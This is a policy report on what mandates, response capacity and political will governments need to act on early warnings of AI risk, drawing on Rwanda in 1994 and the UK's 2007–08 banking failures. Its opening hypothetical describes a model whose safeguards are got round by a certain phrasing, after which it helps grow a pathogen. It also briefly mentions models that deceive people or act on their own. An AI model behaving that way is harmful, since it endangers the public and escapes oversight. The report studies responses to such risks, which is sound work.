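# Legal authority and response capacity: what governments and international bodies need to act on early warnings of AI risk

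## What must be in place before a warning can be acted on

An early warning is information about a coming or growing danger, shared while action could still reduce the harm. For decades, governments and international bodies have run warning systems for storms, epidemics, bank failures and wars, and in the past few years several have begun to build them for artificial intelligence (AI). Much of this work aims to detect danger sooner, but a warning helps only if the office that receives it has the legal authority, people, tools, money and time to act on it.

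Suppose a company sells access to a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its engineers find that a certain way of phrasing requests gets round the model's safeguards, after which it gives usable help with growing a dangerous pathogen. They have no quick fix. The company could switch the model off itself, which would often be the fastest remedy, but it hesitates over the lost business, or cannot reach the copies that other firms run, so it writes to the government instead. The government can take the model offline only if all five steps succeed: someone must detect the danger, verify it, decide what to do, legally authorise the action and carry it out.

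### From detection to execution

In this case the developer detected the problem. Most AI warnings start inside private companies, because developers test their models before release and hold the records of what users ask them. The main public exceptions are AI security institutes (called safety institutes in some countries), which are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The British institute has published evaluation research on more than 30 frontier systems, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), and institutes from several countries run joint tests through an international network.

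AI developers formally notify authorities of dangerous events and near misses through incident reports, but a developer may find a flaw and not report it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that most reporting triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require harm to have already occurred, so developers may have no duty to report a flaw that engineers catch before anyone gets hurt. Developers are also badly placed to know when harm does occur. They can see their model explain how to grow a pathogen, but not what the user does next. Individual employees have even less guidance. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagined a US company whose worried staff do not know which official to contact, or when anyone would take them seriously. They proposed a government hotline with staff trained to recognise an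 AI emergency.

If the letter does arrive, the government has a claim from a company. To check it, officials need access to the model, people who know how to attack its safeguards and, for this flaw, biologists who can judge whether the model's help is real. Without these, they can only trust the company or wait. In *A roadmap for managing disasters*, a Tony Blair Institute paper on climate disasters, Chan and Skorzus describe a "wait-for-verification" approach among officials in poorer countries. These officials wait because committing public money on the strength of a forecast risks both the budget and their reputation, and if the precaution works, there is no disaster to show it was needed. The same reasoning can apply to warnings about AI.

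Someone must be responsible for deciding how to act on a warning. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for passing AI companies' findings to the US government, found that certain risks had no clear owner, especially new ones such as models that deceive people or act on their own. A warning about such a model could reach the government without any agency being responsible for acting on it. The paper proposed a single coordinator that would take in reports and send the important ones to "defender" agencies, with a lead agency for each working group.

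An order is authorised when someone with the legal power to issue it signs it. It must then be carried out on the servers that run the model. If three cloud companies host the model, all three must act. If the developer has released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, copies will be on machines that nobody has listed, and even a valid order will not retrieve them.

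### What a recipient may lawfully do

The recipient of a warning is the government office or international body to which the sender addresses it. Its mandate is its legal authority to take a given action, including the conditions and limits that the law sets. Mandates differ in kind as well as in strength, and people who say that an agency "has authority over AI" often run together four powers:

- to receive information, which lets the agency accept a company's report and keep it confidential;
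- to demand information, which lets it require test results, usage records or access to the model;
- to recommend, which lets it give advice that the company is free to decline;
- to compel, which lets it order the company to act and penalise a refusal.

An office that can only receive information has only what a company chooses to tell it. Even within a government, one agency may have to pay for another's data. Chan and Skorzus report that Kyrgyz law requires the weather and water agency to charge for its data, and that every government agency except the energy ministry has to pay.

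An agency that has one of these powers does not necessarily have the others. One agency may be able to order a shutdown but have no right to the test results that would justify the order in court, while another may have all the documents but no power to issue orders. A duty to "act or explain" falls between advice and command. It requires a recipient either to follow a warning or recommendation or to give reasons for not doing so. Laws that require companies to report incidents ensure that information is passed on, but Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that these laws presume a recipient that can attribute, contain and repair what the companies report.

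### Mandate and capacity

That ability is called response capacity, and it consists of the staff, expertise, tools, money, plans and cooperation that a recipient needs to carry out an action it may lawfully take. A recipient can have the mandate, the capacity, both or neither, and the same letter from a company leads to a different result in each case.

| Mandate | Capacity | Who receives the letter |
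|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A regulator that may order the model offline and has engineers who can confirm the flaw within a day |
| Yes | No | A ministry that may give the same order but employs nobody able to tell whether the flaw is real |
| No | Yes | A testing institute that reproduces the flaw in an afternoon and can only write back to the company |
| No | No | A digital-affairs office with no AI law and no testers, in a country where the model is on sale |

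A ministry with the legal power to issue an order but no testers will either hold the order back or rely on what the company tells it. Some evidence suggests that this imbalance is common. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, assessed 24 countries on information up to the end of August 2026. More than half had relatively stable laws, policies and ethical rules on AI. Fewer than 40% had stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits, around a quarter had them for incident reporting, and about a fifth had them for limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment.

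Usable mandates are probably scarcer than the survey suggests. A writing group at Chinese institutions scored these figures from public documents, which favours whatever governments publish. The category "laws, policies, and ethical rules" is also broad enough to include statements of principles, which give nobody the power to shut down a system.

Mandate and capacity also affect each other. An agency has little reason to hire staff or write a plan for work the law has not assigned to it. Chan and Skorzus found that where no law assigns responsibilities for disasters, agencies communicate inconsistently and lack procedures with clear thresholds for action. They credit Nepal's law, which does assign these responsibilities, with improving coordination.

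### Political will and the warning-response gap

A third condition is political will, the readiness of those in charge to use the mandate and capacity they already have. It is separate from the other two because neither a statute nor a budget supplies it. A minister who has the legal power to order the model offline, and whose own engineers have confirmed the flaw, can still decide that acting is not worth a fight with a large company.

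In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, base their strategy on separating the capacity to act from the will to act. They want governments to build in advance the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development, so that this "Off Switch" exists if and when there is the will to use it. They think the present course probably ends in catastrophe, including human extinction. Someone who disagrees with that forecast can still accept the case for building capacity first, because political will can form within days of a disaster, while training a testing team takes longer.

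The term "warning-response gap" comes from conflict prevention and describes the recurring pattern in which someone correctly warns of a danger and no adequate action follows. According to *Conflict prevention and early warnings* (2011), a post on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva, the catastrophes of Rwanda and Bosnia set off a debate about this gap in the 1990s. Outside powers had intervened too late or not at all, and spending went mostly to softening the effects of wars. George and Holl (1997) took up the subject for the Carnegie Corporation of New York in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. Identifying a gap requires judging the warning separately from the response. Under the rule in *Early Warning of Armed Conflict*, a warning is early if it leaves time to attempt prevention, whether or not anyone does.

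Three decades later, the gap remains. In *Warning Without Response*, an essay for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, Monnier, Benett and colleagues count more than 60 armed conflicts in 2024, a third more than ten years earlier, even though forecasting tools had improved greatly. They give several reasons for the gap. Mandates are ambiguous, institutions work in isolation from one another, and nobody has settled what should trigger a response. Many places lack the means to respond quickly, and political will is often limited. Some systems also detect the first violence without explaining its causes, so recipients cannot tell which action would help. These problems persist even though, according to an International Monetary Fund paper the essay cites, each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had a conflict.

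There is dispute over how much of the gap to blame on a lack of will. Wulf and Debiel (2010), in *Systemic Disconnects*, asked why regional organisations such as the African Union make poor use of their own warning systems. They list institutional rigidity and lack of capacity, but think the most important structural defect is probably that governments are unwilling or unable to react. Unwillingness and inability need different remedies. Wulf and Debiel add that certain governments make sure the regional bodies stay weak, which means that a lack of will can, over the years, become a lack of mandate and capacity. They advise that a warning system should define whom it will alert and who should respond at each level of authority.

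Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, object that research on the gap between warning and response over-emphasises political will and treats the warning itself as unproblematic. They want a clearer distinction between signs of trouble and actual warnings. The objection has force because any inaction can be blamed on a lack of will after the event, even when the office involved had no power to act or had received only a vague memo. That explanation is informative only if the recipient got an intelligible warning and had both the mandate and the capacity to act on it.

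### The time test

Even a willing recipient with full powers can be too slow. Lead time is the time between a warning and the moment after which action no longer prevents the harm. It must exceed the time the recipient needs to verify the warning, to authorise a response (deciding on one included) and to execute it:

$$L > V + A + E$$

To put invented numbers on the Monday letter example, suppose that a malicious user will have everything he needs from the model in 72 hours. The agency takes 24 hours to confirm the flaw, 12 to authorise an order under a standing power (one it already holds), and 24 to remove the model from every server. The order takes effect after 60 hours, 12 hours before the user has what he needs.

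Without a standing power, parliament must first pass a law. Verification and execution still take 48 hours, which leaves parliament less than a day. If it needed thirty days, which would be quick, the total would be 768 hours.

If the agency has its standing power again, but so many firms host the model that execution takes 60 hours, the total is 96 hours, a day too late. Faster legal work alone would not be enough, because even with no time spent on authorisation the response would take 84 hours. The agency would need a faster way to reach the servers or an earlier warning.

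The sum assumes that each step waits for the one before. Lawyers can draft an order while the testers are still working, so an organised recipient can finish sooner than the sum suggests. Late action may also be worth taking, because a shutdown in hour 80 still prevents further use. But nobody knows the exact lead time when the letter arrives, and a recipient that skips verification to save a day must also weigh the harm a mistaken shutdown would do. For most armed conflicts, *Early Warning of Armed Conflict* puts a desirable warning period at one to six months. A flaw in a model already on sale may allow far less time, and a report sent only after harm is confirmed comes too late for the first victims.

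Recipients can do some of this work before any warning comes. A trigger is a condition agreed in advance that, once met, starts a set action or releases set funds. Chan and Skorzus recommend that disaster agencies define triggers in units such as rainfall or wind speed, so that officials agree before a storm on when to act. AI does not yet have comparable measurements. *Coordinated Disclosure* reports that many of the experts consulted complained independently that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. If a trigger is vague, officials will still have to argue about whether to act when a warning comes. It is easier to find out how long a response would take. Wasil and colleagues urged the US government to hold regular emergency drills, and an agency that has never rehearsed taking a model offline can only guess how long it would need.

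## Rwanda in 1994: a peacekeeping force warned of planned killings

In August 1993 the government of Rwanda, dominated by politicians from the Hutu majority, signed a peace agreement with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a rebel movement led by exiles from the Tutsi minority. The two sides agreed to share power and asked for an international force to supervise the transition. The United Nations sent the Assistance Mission for Rwanda (UNAMIR), which grew to about 2,500 people under a Canadian general, Roméo Dallaire. In April 1994 Hutu extremists began to kill Tutsi and moderate Hutu, and within about 100 days some 800,000 people were dead. Dallaire had sent UN headquarters a warning in January, almost three months earlier.

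### The cable and the reply

On 11 January 1994, Dallaire sent a coded cable to Maurice Baril, the Secretary-General's military adviser in New York. The cable, *Request for Protection of Informant* (Dallaire, 1994), reported the claims of a senior trainer in the Interahamwe, the militia of the president's party. The trainer said the militia had prepared 1,700 men in army camps and placed them around Kigali, the capital, in groups of 40. He had orders to register every Tutsi in the city, suspected that the purpose was extermination, and said his men could kill up to 1,000 Tutsi in 20 minutes. He said the militia also hoped to provoke Belgian peacekeepers into using force and then kill some of them, so that Belgium would withdraw. He offered to show UNAMIR a cache of at least 135 weapons if it protected him and his family.

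Dallaire intended to act within 36 hours. He asked for guidance on protecting the informant, but he presented the raid on the cache as something he was going to do.

In 1999 an independent United Nations inquiry under Ingvar Carlsson, a former Swedish prime minister, reconstructed the UN's response from the archives. The peacekeeping department, which Kofi Annan then headed, first told the mission to take no action, not even reconnaissance, until it had clear guidance. Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, the mission's civilian head, replied that the informant had to distribute the weapons within 24 to 48 hours. Headquarters then refused to allow the raid, saying it exceeded the force's mandate. It told Dallaire and Booh-Booh to take the information to President Juvénal Habyarimana, whose own party ran the militia, and to inform the Belgian, French and American ambassadors. Habyarimana promised to investigate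 but never reported back. According to Booh-Booh, the party's president seemed unnerved and reportedly ordered weapons to be handed out faster.

UNAMIR's mandate, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 872* (1993), allowed it to "contribute to the security of the city of Kigali", including "within a weapons-secure area established by the parties". Most of its other tasks were to monitor, investigate and report. Dallaire thought that his troops could raid an arms cache inside the area, but Annan, Baril and two colleagues disagreed because the Rwandan parties were responsible for it. The drafting history supported headquarters' reading. The Secretary-General had proposed that the force help to recover illegal arms, but the Council left this out and added that the parties would establish the area.

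The inquiry saw no reason to criticise this reading of the mandate, but it found serious mistakes in what followed. Officials did not brief the Secretary-General on the cable or tell the Security Council, the one body that could have widened the mandate. On 2 February Booh-Booh reported that security was getting worse by the day and asked permission for operations against arms caches. Dallaire pressed again on 15 February, and headquarters answered that public security was a matter for the Rwandan authorities. By mid-March, searches with the Rwandan police had found only 16 weapons and 100 grenades.

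### A smaller force, then a larger one on paper

On the evening of 6 April, unknown attackers shot down Habyarimana's plane. The Presidential Guard set up its first roadblock within the hour, and the next day soldiers killed the prime minister and ten Belgian peacekeepers who had gone to protect her. Belgium withdrew its contingent, as the militia had hoped, and lobbied for the whole mission to leave. On 21 April, two weeks into the killing, the Council voted unanimously to cut the force to about 270. The Secretary-General asked it to reconsider on 29 April, by which time an estimated 200,000 people had died. The Council took until 17 May to adopt resolution 918, which authorised a larger force to help protect civilians but achieved little, according to the inquiry's figures.

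| Date | Event | Troops |
|---|---|---|
| August 1993 | A UN survey team estimates what the mission needs | 4,500 |
| September 1993 | The Secretary-General recommends a smaller force | 2,548 |
| 21 April 1994 | The Council reduces the force | about 270 |
| 17 May 1994 | Resolution 918 authorises a larger force | 5,500 |
| 19 June 1994 | Actual strength | 503 |
| 25 July 1994 | Actual strength | 550 |

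By late July the RPF had won the war and the genocide was over. A few African governments had offered soldiers if someone else paid for and equipped them, and most UN members had offered nothing. According to the UN Security Council (1994) record, the draft also left the next phase of deployment to "further review and action", and the Council endorsed a full deployment plan only on 8 June. An American diplomat who had urged a stronger mission recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2019) that the new mandate took more than a month, and the troops and equipment took another three months.

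In January the immediate obstacle was the mandate, and after May it was the lack of troops. But UNAMIR had been short of resources from the beginning. It asked for 22 armoured personnel carriers and received eight, of which five were roadworthy. The Bangladeshi contingent arrived without basic supplies. Two days after the plane crash, most units had enough drinking water for one or two days and food for two days at most. The Security Council had told the Secretary-General in Resolution 872 to look for savings. Dallaire believed that he could seize one cache, but Feil (1998), in *Preventing Genocide*, a report to the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict, saw no guarantee that the mission could have acted pre-emptively or sustained operations, even with adequate warning.

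Carlsson's inquiry reached a similar view in December 1999. It said the "overriding failure" was a lack of resources and of will to make the necessary commitment. It thought that 2,500 troops should have been able to stop or at least limit the first massacres, but that this force lacked the training, equipment and leadership to do so. It spread responsibility among the Secretary-General, his officials, the Council, UNAMIR and the UN's member states.

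### How clearly the cable foretold genocide

The cable, which many accounts call the "genocide fax", was a less clear forecast than that name suggests. Its subject line concerned protection for an informant. The informant suspected that a register of Tutsi in Kigali was meant for their extermination, but the cable did not mention extermination elsewhere in the country. Dallaire wrote that he had reservations about the man's sudden change of heart and could not fully exclude a trap. Documents published in 2014 by the National Security Archive at George Washington University show the informant, Jean-Pierre Turatsinze, as a more complicated figure than earlier accounts had. He was half Hutu and half Tutsi and operated on both sides of the political divide. Even in early March, Dallaire told ambassadors that he doubted the latest killings in Kigali had an ethnic motive.

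But the informant gave numbers and a method and offered proof, and part of his account came true when soldiers killed Belgian peacekeepers and Belgium withdrew its troops. Headquarters also had other warnings. In August 1993 the UN had published a report by one of its human rights investigators, Waly Bacre Ndiaye, who found that attackers were targeting Tutsi solely because of their ethnicity and discussed whether the word genocide applied. The team that planned UNAMIR apparently did not know of the report, and Dallaire later said he would have reconsidered the size of the force if he had. On 23 February 1994 Dallaire reported death-squad target lists and warned that any spark "could have catastrophic consequences". The people the UN inquiry interviewed disagreed about whether anyone could have predicted a genocide, but the inquiry concluded that nobody could reasonably have disregarded the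 risk.

Headquarters could have acted usefully in January without settling that question. A visit to the cache would probably have exposed the informant if he was lying, though it carried some risk of an ambush. The first reply ruled out even reconnaissance. Doubts about the informant were a good reason to check his story, but headquarters instead took it to the party he had accused. That alerted the militia's leaders and left the UN no better informed.

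### Whether 5,000 troops could have stopped it

Feil based his estimate on a meeting of senior military officers at Georgetown University in January 1997. He concluded that a modern force of 5,000, drawn mainly from one country and sent between 7 and 21 April, could have significantly altered the outcome. Dallaire planned to secure Kigali first and then move outwards, but several of the officers wanted the whole force to arrive at once and stop all violence, including the RPF's advance. They argued that soldiers could not tell genocide from civil war, and that a force that acted only behind government lines would seem to be helping the rebels. They still thought 5,000 was about right, partly because of how the killers behaved around determined foreign troops. The soldiers who evacuated Westerners in April met little resistance, as did a French force in June. Even UNAMIR's last 450 people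 gave thousands of Rwandans some protection.

Kuperman was much more pessimistic in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention*. He calculated that even if Western leaders had ordered an intervention as soon as they knew of a nationwide genocide, it would have come too late to save more than a quarter of the 500,000 Tutsi who died. By 21 April, the end of Feil's window, about half of the victims were already dead, many of them killed in the churches, schools and stadiums where they had taken refuge.

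Kuperman thought that stopping the killing across the country would take about 13,500 soldiers with 26,550 tons of equipment and supplies. At an optimistic 800 tons a day, the airlift alone would last

$$\frac{26{,}550}{800} \approx 33 \text{ days}$$

Some units could have started work earlier, and a smaller force would have arrived sooner. But he doubted that 5,000 soldiers could police Kigali and also stop massacres in the countryside, where most Rwandans lived.

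The result also depends on when the order could have gone out. Kuperman held that President Clinton could not have known of an attempted genocide until about 20 April. Des Forges (2000), in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda*, replied that US officials knew within two days of the first killings that extremists with a genocidal agenda had murdered Rwanda's legitimate authorities. If she was right, the order could have gone out about twelve days earlier, during the fastest phase of the killing, and saved many more people, though the airlift would have taken just as long.

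Kuperman is more convincing about the countryside, because a force that had to assemble and fly in could not have reached the villages in the first week. Feil's estimate is more plausible for Kigali, where the killers could see foreign troops and adjusted to their actions. Kuperman also accepts that a reinforced UNAMIR with a broader mandate might have averted the genocide if it had been in place months earlier. Belgium's foreign minister asked for a stronger mandate in a letter that UN records date to February or March, but the Secretariat does not seem to have given it serious attention. Dallaire's cable arrived 85 days before the plane crash, which was enough time to send reinforcements. After the crash, no force outside the country could have arrived before the massacres began.

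### Law and political will

The officials who refused the raid in January gave a legal reason, and they seem to have believed it. But the Security Council had written the mandate only three months earlier and had deliberately kept it narrow. During the planning, the US delegation suggested a symbolic presence of 100 people, and France thought 1,000 would be enough. After Pakistani and American peacekeepers died in Somalia in 1993, the United States and other permanent Council members pressed the peacekeeping department daily to avoid a repetition, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum.

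Headquarters was more flexible about the mandate when foreigners were in danger. On 9 April it told Dallaire to make every effort to stay within his mandate, but allowed him to go beyond it if necessary to evacuate foreign nationals. Belgium, France, Italy and the United States mounted evacuations within days of the crash. In June, after UN officials had searched for troops for over a month, France and its partners provided thousands of soldiers for a separate operation, which the Council authorised to use force.

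A lack of political will explains only part of what happened. Nobody told the Council about the cable, so nobody knows whether the Council would have widened the mandate in January. UN officials assumed it would not. They were also managing about 70,000 peacekeepers while member states owed more than $1 billion for peacekeeping. Dallaire was ready to act but obeyed an order not to. The legal limit on him, set by resolution 872 and headquarters' reading of it, reflected governments' unwillingness to take risks in Rwanda.

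### The Gambia and the regional warning systems

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) had both the authority and the troops to respond to a crisis in The Gambia in January 2017. President Yahya Jammeh had lost an election in December, conceded, and then refused to leave. A 1999 ECOWAS protocol already allowed member states to authorise a military mission when someone tried to overthrow an elected government. Senegal and other members assembled several thousand troops. On 19 January the winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and asked for help. Troops crossed the border the same day, and Jammeh went into exile on 21 January. ECOWAS's legal authority was less secure than the protocol suggests, because the UN Security Council backed its efforts without authorising force, and defenders of the intervention rely heavily on Barrow's invitation.

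The Gambia was a much easier case than Rwanda. It is a small country, Senegal surrounds it on land, and its army chose not to fight. Everyone knew when Jammeh's term would end. ECOWAS needed one man to leave office, while Dallaire faced militias spread through the population of a country close to civil war. Standing authority and nearby troops probably made the threat to Jammeh credible, but they might not have stopped a genocide.

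ECOWAS and the African Union (AU) both run conflict warning systems. The AU's rules require the head of its Commission to use the warnings to advise its Peace and Security Council. The UN had a weaker link between warnings and decision-makers in 1994, when the departments that followed Rwanda did not normally attend the Security Council's private consultations. A formal link achieves little if member governments will not or cannot react, and Wulf and Debiel saw this failure to react as the main weakness of the regional systems.

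A warning may be about one of those governments. Rwanda held a seat on the Security Council from January 1994, and officials told the Carlsson inquiry that they felt less able to share information with the other members because Rwanda was present. Regional bodies routinely face this problem, and the AU's Peace and Security Council has complained that member states deny credible warnings of crises at home. ECOWAS has opened national centres to pass warnings more directly to a country's own ministries. This can help when the ministries want to prevent violence, but not when people in the government are planning it, as they were in Rwanda.

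## The 2007–08 financial crisis: a central bank that could warn but not act

Unlike Dallaire, who commanded the troops he wanted to use, the Bank of England spent the years before the financial crisis warning about a banking system that it no longer supervised. In 1997, the government had moved bank regulation from the Bank, the United Kingdom's central bank, to a single regulator for the whole financial industry, the Financial Services Authority (FSA). The Treasury, the finance ministry, decided whether to rescue a bank with public money. Officials called the three bodies the Tripartite Authorities.

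The Bank could still lend to a bank in trouble if the Treasury authorised a rescue, and it could publish warnings. Its half-yearly *Financial Stability Report* set out the main dangers to the financial system for firms, foreign authorities and the public, but none of these readers had to reply or change anything.

Britain also had no special law for closing a failing bank. Banks went through the same insolvency procedure as any other company, in which an administrator or liquidator looks after the creditors and payments normally stop. That suits an ordinary company, but a bank that stops payments locks its customers out of their savings and loses most of what a buyer would want. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2007) explained this problem in April of that year. It noted that the United States had a separate regime for banks, and suggested that Britain consider options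 such as a bridge bank, a new entity that keeps a failed bank's essential services running until someone buys it. Britain still had no such option when one of its banks began to fail less than five months later.

### What the Bank's warnings flagged and missed

In July 2006, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2006) listed six weaknesses. Investors were accepting little reward for risk, companies and households were borrowing heavily, and large imbalances had built up between the major economies. The financial system also depended on a few very large international banks and on shared payment and settlement networks. Staff estimated that an extreme shock from some of these weaknesses could use up nearly a year's profits at the major UK banks but would probably do little damage to their capital. They acknowledged that their method was better at measuring credit risk (that borrowers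 will not repay) than liquidity risk (that a bank cannot raise cash when it needs it), the kind that brought down Northern Rock.

The April 2007 edition came closer. Losses were rising on American sub-prime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records, and the Bank warned that similar trouble in a bigger market could have more serious consequences. Lenders who sold their loans on had less reason to check the borrowers, and the buyers knew little about them. If such loans could no longer be sold, banks would be left with loans they had planned to sell. But the overview opened by calling the UK financial system "highly resilient". It said that banks had come to rely more on wholesale funding, which is money borrowed from other financial institutions instead of savers, but that their use of the riskier short-term kind was more modest.

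After the crisis began, officials conceded that they had underestimated it. Deputy Governor John Gieve said in October 2007 that a repricing of risk had been due, but that neither firms nor authorities had foreseen its "speed and ferocity" (Langton, 2007, *Repricing of risk tests resilience of financial system, Bank of England says*).

Some people in the markets agreed with the warnings and told the Bank of England that risk was priced too low. They carried on anyway because they feared losing market share, according to the Bank's October report (Bank of England, 2007). A clearer warning would not have solved this. A bank that cuts back on risky lending alone loses customers to its rivals, so it has good reason to wait until someone makes all banks cut back together, which the Bank of England had no power to do in 2007.

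### The exercises that found the gap

The authorities had known about the gap in the law for three years. In 2004 they rehearsed what they would do if a major financial institution ran short of cash. The organisers reported that thinking was "relatively undeveloped" on how to handle an insolvent firm whose failure would threaten others, and on who would do it. In 2005 the authorities concluded that existing law allowed them only to bail out such a firm or let it fail, and that these options would not be enough in a crisis.

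Little followed from that conclusion. The economy was doing well, and the Treasury did not consider the work a priority. After further exercises in December 2006 and March 2007, the authorities decided to develop a special procedure for banks, and in May they agreed to write a consultation document. They published a discussion paper in October 2007, a month after the run on Northern Rock. *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), an inquiry by the National Audit Office, which audits British government departments, describes these events.

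The authorities had plenty of practice. The Bank's April 2007 report lists 15 tests since 2003, nine about keeping businesses running through disruptions such as a flu pandemic and six about financial crises. These tests improved communication between the three bodies, and at least one revealed the missing legal power. But only Parliament could grant that power, and the Treasury, which would have had to ask for it, had other priorities.

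The Treasury also had a small financial stability team before the crisis, with one senior civil servant and 16 officials. The Public Accounts Committee found that very few people in the department had the skills the crisis required (UK Parliament, *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock*, 2009).

### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was the country's fifth-largest mortgage lender, with assets of more than £100 billion. It had grown quickly by funding its mortgages in the wholesale markets. When banks became wary of lending to each other in August 2007, it could not replace the loans that fell due, and it asked the Bank of England for help. The BBC reported the rescue at 8.30 pm on 13 September, before anyone had announced it. By the next day customers were queuing outside branches in the first run on a British bank since Victorian times, according to the Treasury Committee's *Select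 Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*.

Over the following days customers withdrew £4.6 billion, about a fifth of the bank's retail deposits. The Treasury announced on 17 September that it would guarantee the rest. The queues disappeared, though savers took out another £4.4 billion by the end of the month. The MPs on the Treasury Committee mainly blamed Northern Rock's directors and said the FSA had "systematically failed" as supervisor. They also criticised all three authorities for not planning how to announce a guarantee.

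The guarantee gave the Treasury time, but it had no good options for dealing with the bank. Ordinary insolvency would have kept depositors from their money for months and might have cost taxpayers between £2 billion and £10 billion. Winding the bank down would also have been difficult because Northern Rock closed accounts by hand. It needed 10 to 12 weeks to repay everyone, with errors in perhaps a quarter of cases. The government could not nationalise the bank because no law allowed it and nobody had drafted one. Meanwhile, public guarantees grew to cover as much as £51 billion, and Northern Rock kept lending some customers up to 125% of the value of their homes.

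Parliament passed an emergency law, the Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008, and the Treasury took over the bank on 22 February 2008. This was 161 days after the Treasury announced the rescue loan. The earlier lack of such a law explains only part of the delay, because the Treasury preferred a private buyer and spent months looking for one.

Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender, got into trouble seven months later, with the emergency law already in force. On Saturday 27 September 2008 the FSA ruled that it could no longer take deposits. By Monday the Spanish-owned bank Abbey had bought its branches and savings accounts, and the state had taken the rest. The National Audit Office credited both the legal powers and the authorities' preparation. They had watched the company for some time, worked through their options and researched possible buyers. Bradford & Bingley also relied less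 on wholesale funding than the earlier lender, and the industry's compensation scheme could help pay for the transfer. Even so, the authorities could hardly have acted in a weekend without a law already in place.

The authorities had the power to deal with one bank but were not ready to deal with all of them. In a second review, published that December, the National Audit Office (2009) found that the full extent of the October 2008 crisis became clear only a few days before it struck.

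### Sermons and burials

Parliament had just made the Bank of England legally responsible for financial stability when its Governor, Mervyn King, spoke to the City of London's bankers at the Mansion House in June 2009. King (2009) said the Bank had only its voice and its new powers over failing banks to meet that responsibility. He compared it to a church whose congregation turns up for weddings and burials "but ignores the sermons in between". He doubted that warnings would persuade people to give up something that seemed highly profitable to them.

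King was also defending his institution, and the Bank's warnings had been milder than the word "sermons" suggests. He was more self-critical in a 2012 radio lecture, which Tan quoted in *The Spectator*. He repeated that the Bank had lost the power to regulate banks, but admitted that it had not imagined the scale of the disaster and should have "shouted from the rooftops". Louder warnings might have persuaded the Treasury to prepare a law sooner, but would probably have had less effect on the banks, which were competing for business that was still profitable.

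The Banking Act 2009 replaced the emergency law on failing banks with a permanent procedure that starts before a bank has run out of money. The supervisor must first find that the bank is failing or likely to fail, and that nothing else is likely to fix the problem. The Bank of England can then sell the business to another firm or move it to a bridge bank, and the Treasury can take it into temporary public ownership. Shareholders cannot veto these actions. The Act became law in February 2009, and the Bank used it the next month on the Dunfermline Building Society, a Scottish mortgage lender.

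In his speech, King also asked for "macro-prudential" tools, meaning rules that protect the financial system as a whole rather than individual firms. He warned against rushing to assemble them, because nobody yet knew precisely which interventions would work.

### Powers to recommend and to direct

In the Financial Services Act 2012, Parliament created a body to use such tools. The Act abolished the FSA and returned bank supervision to the Bank of England, through a new Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). A separate Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over policing how firms treat customers and markets. The Act set up the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) inside the Bank to look for risks to the whole system, and the FPC has two main ways to act on them.

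It can make recommendations to almost anyone, including the Treasury and banks. It can require the PRA and the FCA to comply with its recommendations or explain in writing why they have not.

The committee can also give the PRA or the FCA a direction, which the regulator must carry out as soon as reasonably practicable. It can direct only the use of tools that the Treasury has listed in an order approved by Parliament, and it cannot aim a direction at one named firm. Elected politicians therefore approve the tools in advance, and the committee then has a standing power to decide when to use them.

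The FPC's best-known intervention was its June 2014 recommendation that the PRA and FCA limit large mortgages. House prices were rising fast, and the committee worried that households would take on debts they could not afford if interest rates rose. It recommended that no more than 15% of a lender's new residential mortgages, counted by number, should be for 4.5 times the borrower's income or more. Lenders that issued less than £100 million of residential mortgages a year were exempt.

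Take a household with an income of £40,000. Its mortgage counts towards the limit if it borrows at least

$$4.5 \times £40{,}000 = £180{,}000$$

A lender that grants 20,000 mortgages in a year may make this many loans of that relative size:

$$0.15 \times 20{,}000 = 3{,}000$$

The other 17,000 must be smaller in relation to income. The lender may still offer a family a loan of five times its income if it has not used up the 3,000. The rule limits how many heavily indebted households a lender adds each year without banning any single loan. The committee described it as insurance and did not expect it to restrict most lenders immediately.

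It also removed the fear of losing customers to competitors, which had kept firms from acting before the crisis. A lender that turned away a risky customer in 2006 could expect a competitor to take him, but from October 2014 the regulators applied the same limit to all the large lenders. In 2025 the committee loosened the limit so that individual lenders could exceed 15% while the market as a whole stayed in line with it.

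The FPC chose a recommendation partly because it had no power to issue directions on mortgages. The Treasury added that power in 2015. The regulators still acted within about three months, probably as fast as they would have obeyed an order. But the PRA was part of the Bank, and the Governor chaired both the PRA's board and the FPC, so the case is weak evidence of what a recommendation can do when the recipient is independent or unwilling.

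### The European Systemic Risk Board and act or explain

The European Union (EU) set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) at the end of 2010 to watch for dangers to the financial system across its member states. The board brings together central bankers and supervisors. It can issue warnings and recommendations, but it cannot give orders to a bank, a regulator or a government.

An ESRB warning describes a serious risk, but the recipient has no legal duty to respond. A recommendation specifies an action and a deadline, and the recipient must report what it has done, or justify doing nothing, to the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council of member governments and the European Commission. The ESRB then assesses the answer. If it finds that the recipient has neither followed the recommendation nor given an adequate reason, it informs the Parliament and the Council. It can also publish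 its recommendations, so that voters and investors can see what a government has declined to do.

This process requires the recipient to reply and makes a bad excuse embarrassing, but it carries no fine. It therefore works best when the recipient cares about its reputation and someone competent reads the reply.

| Instrument | Who can use it | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | ESRB | Nothing specific |
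| Recommendation | ESRB | Act, or justify inaction to the ESRB and the main EU institutions |
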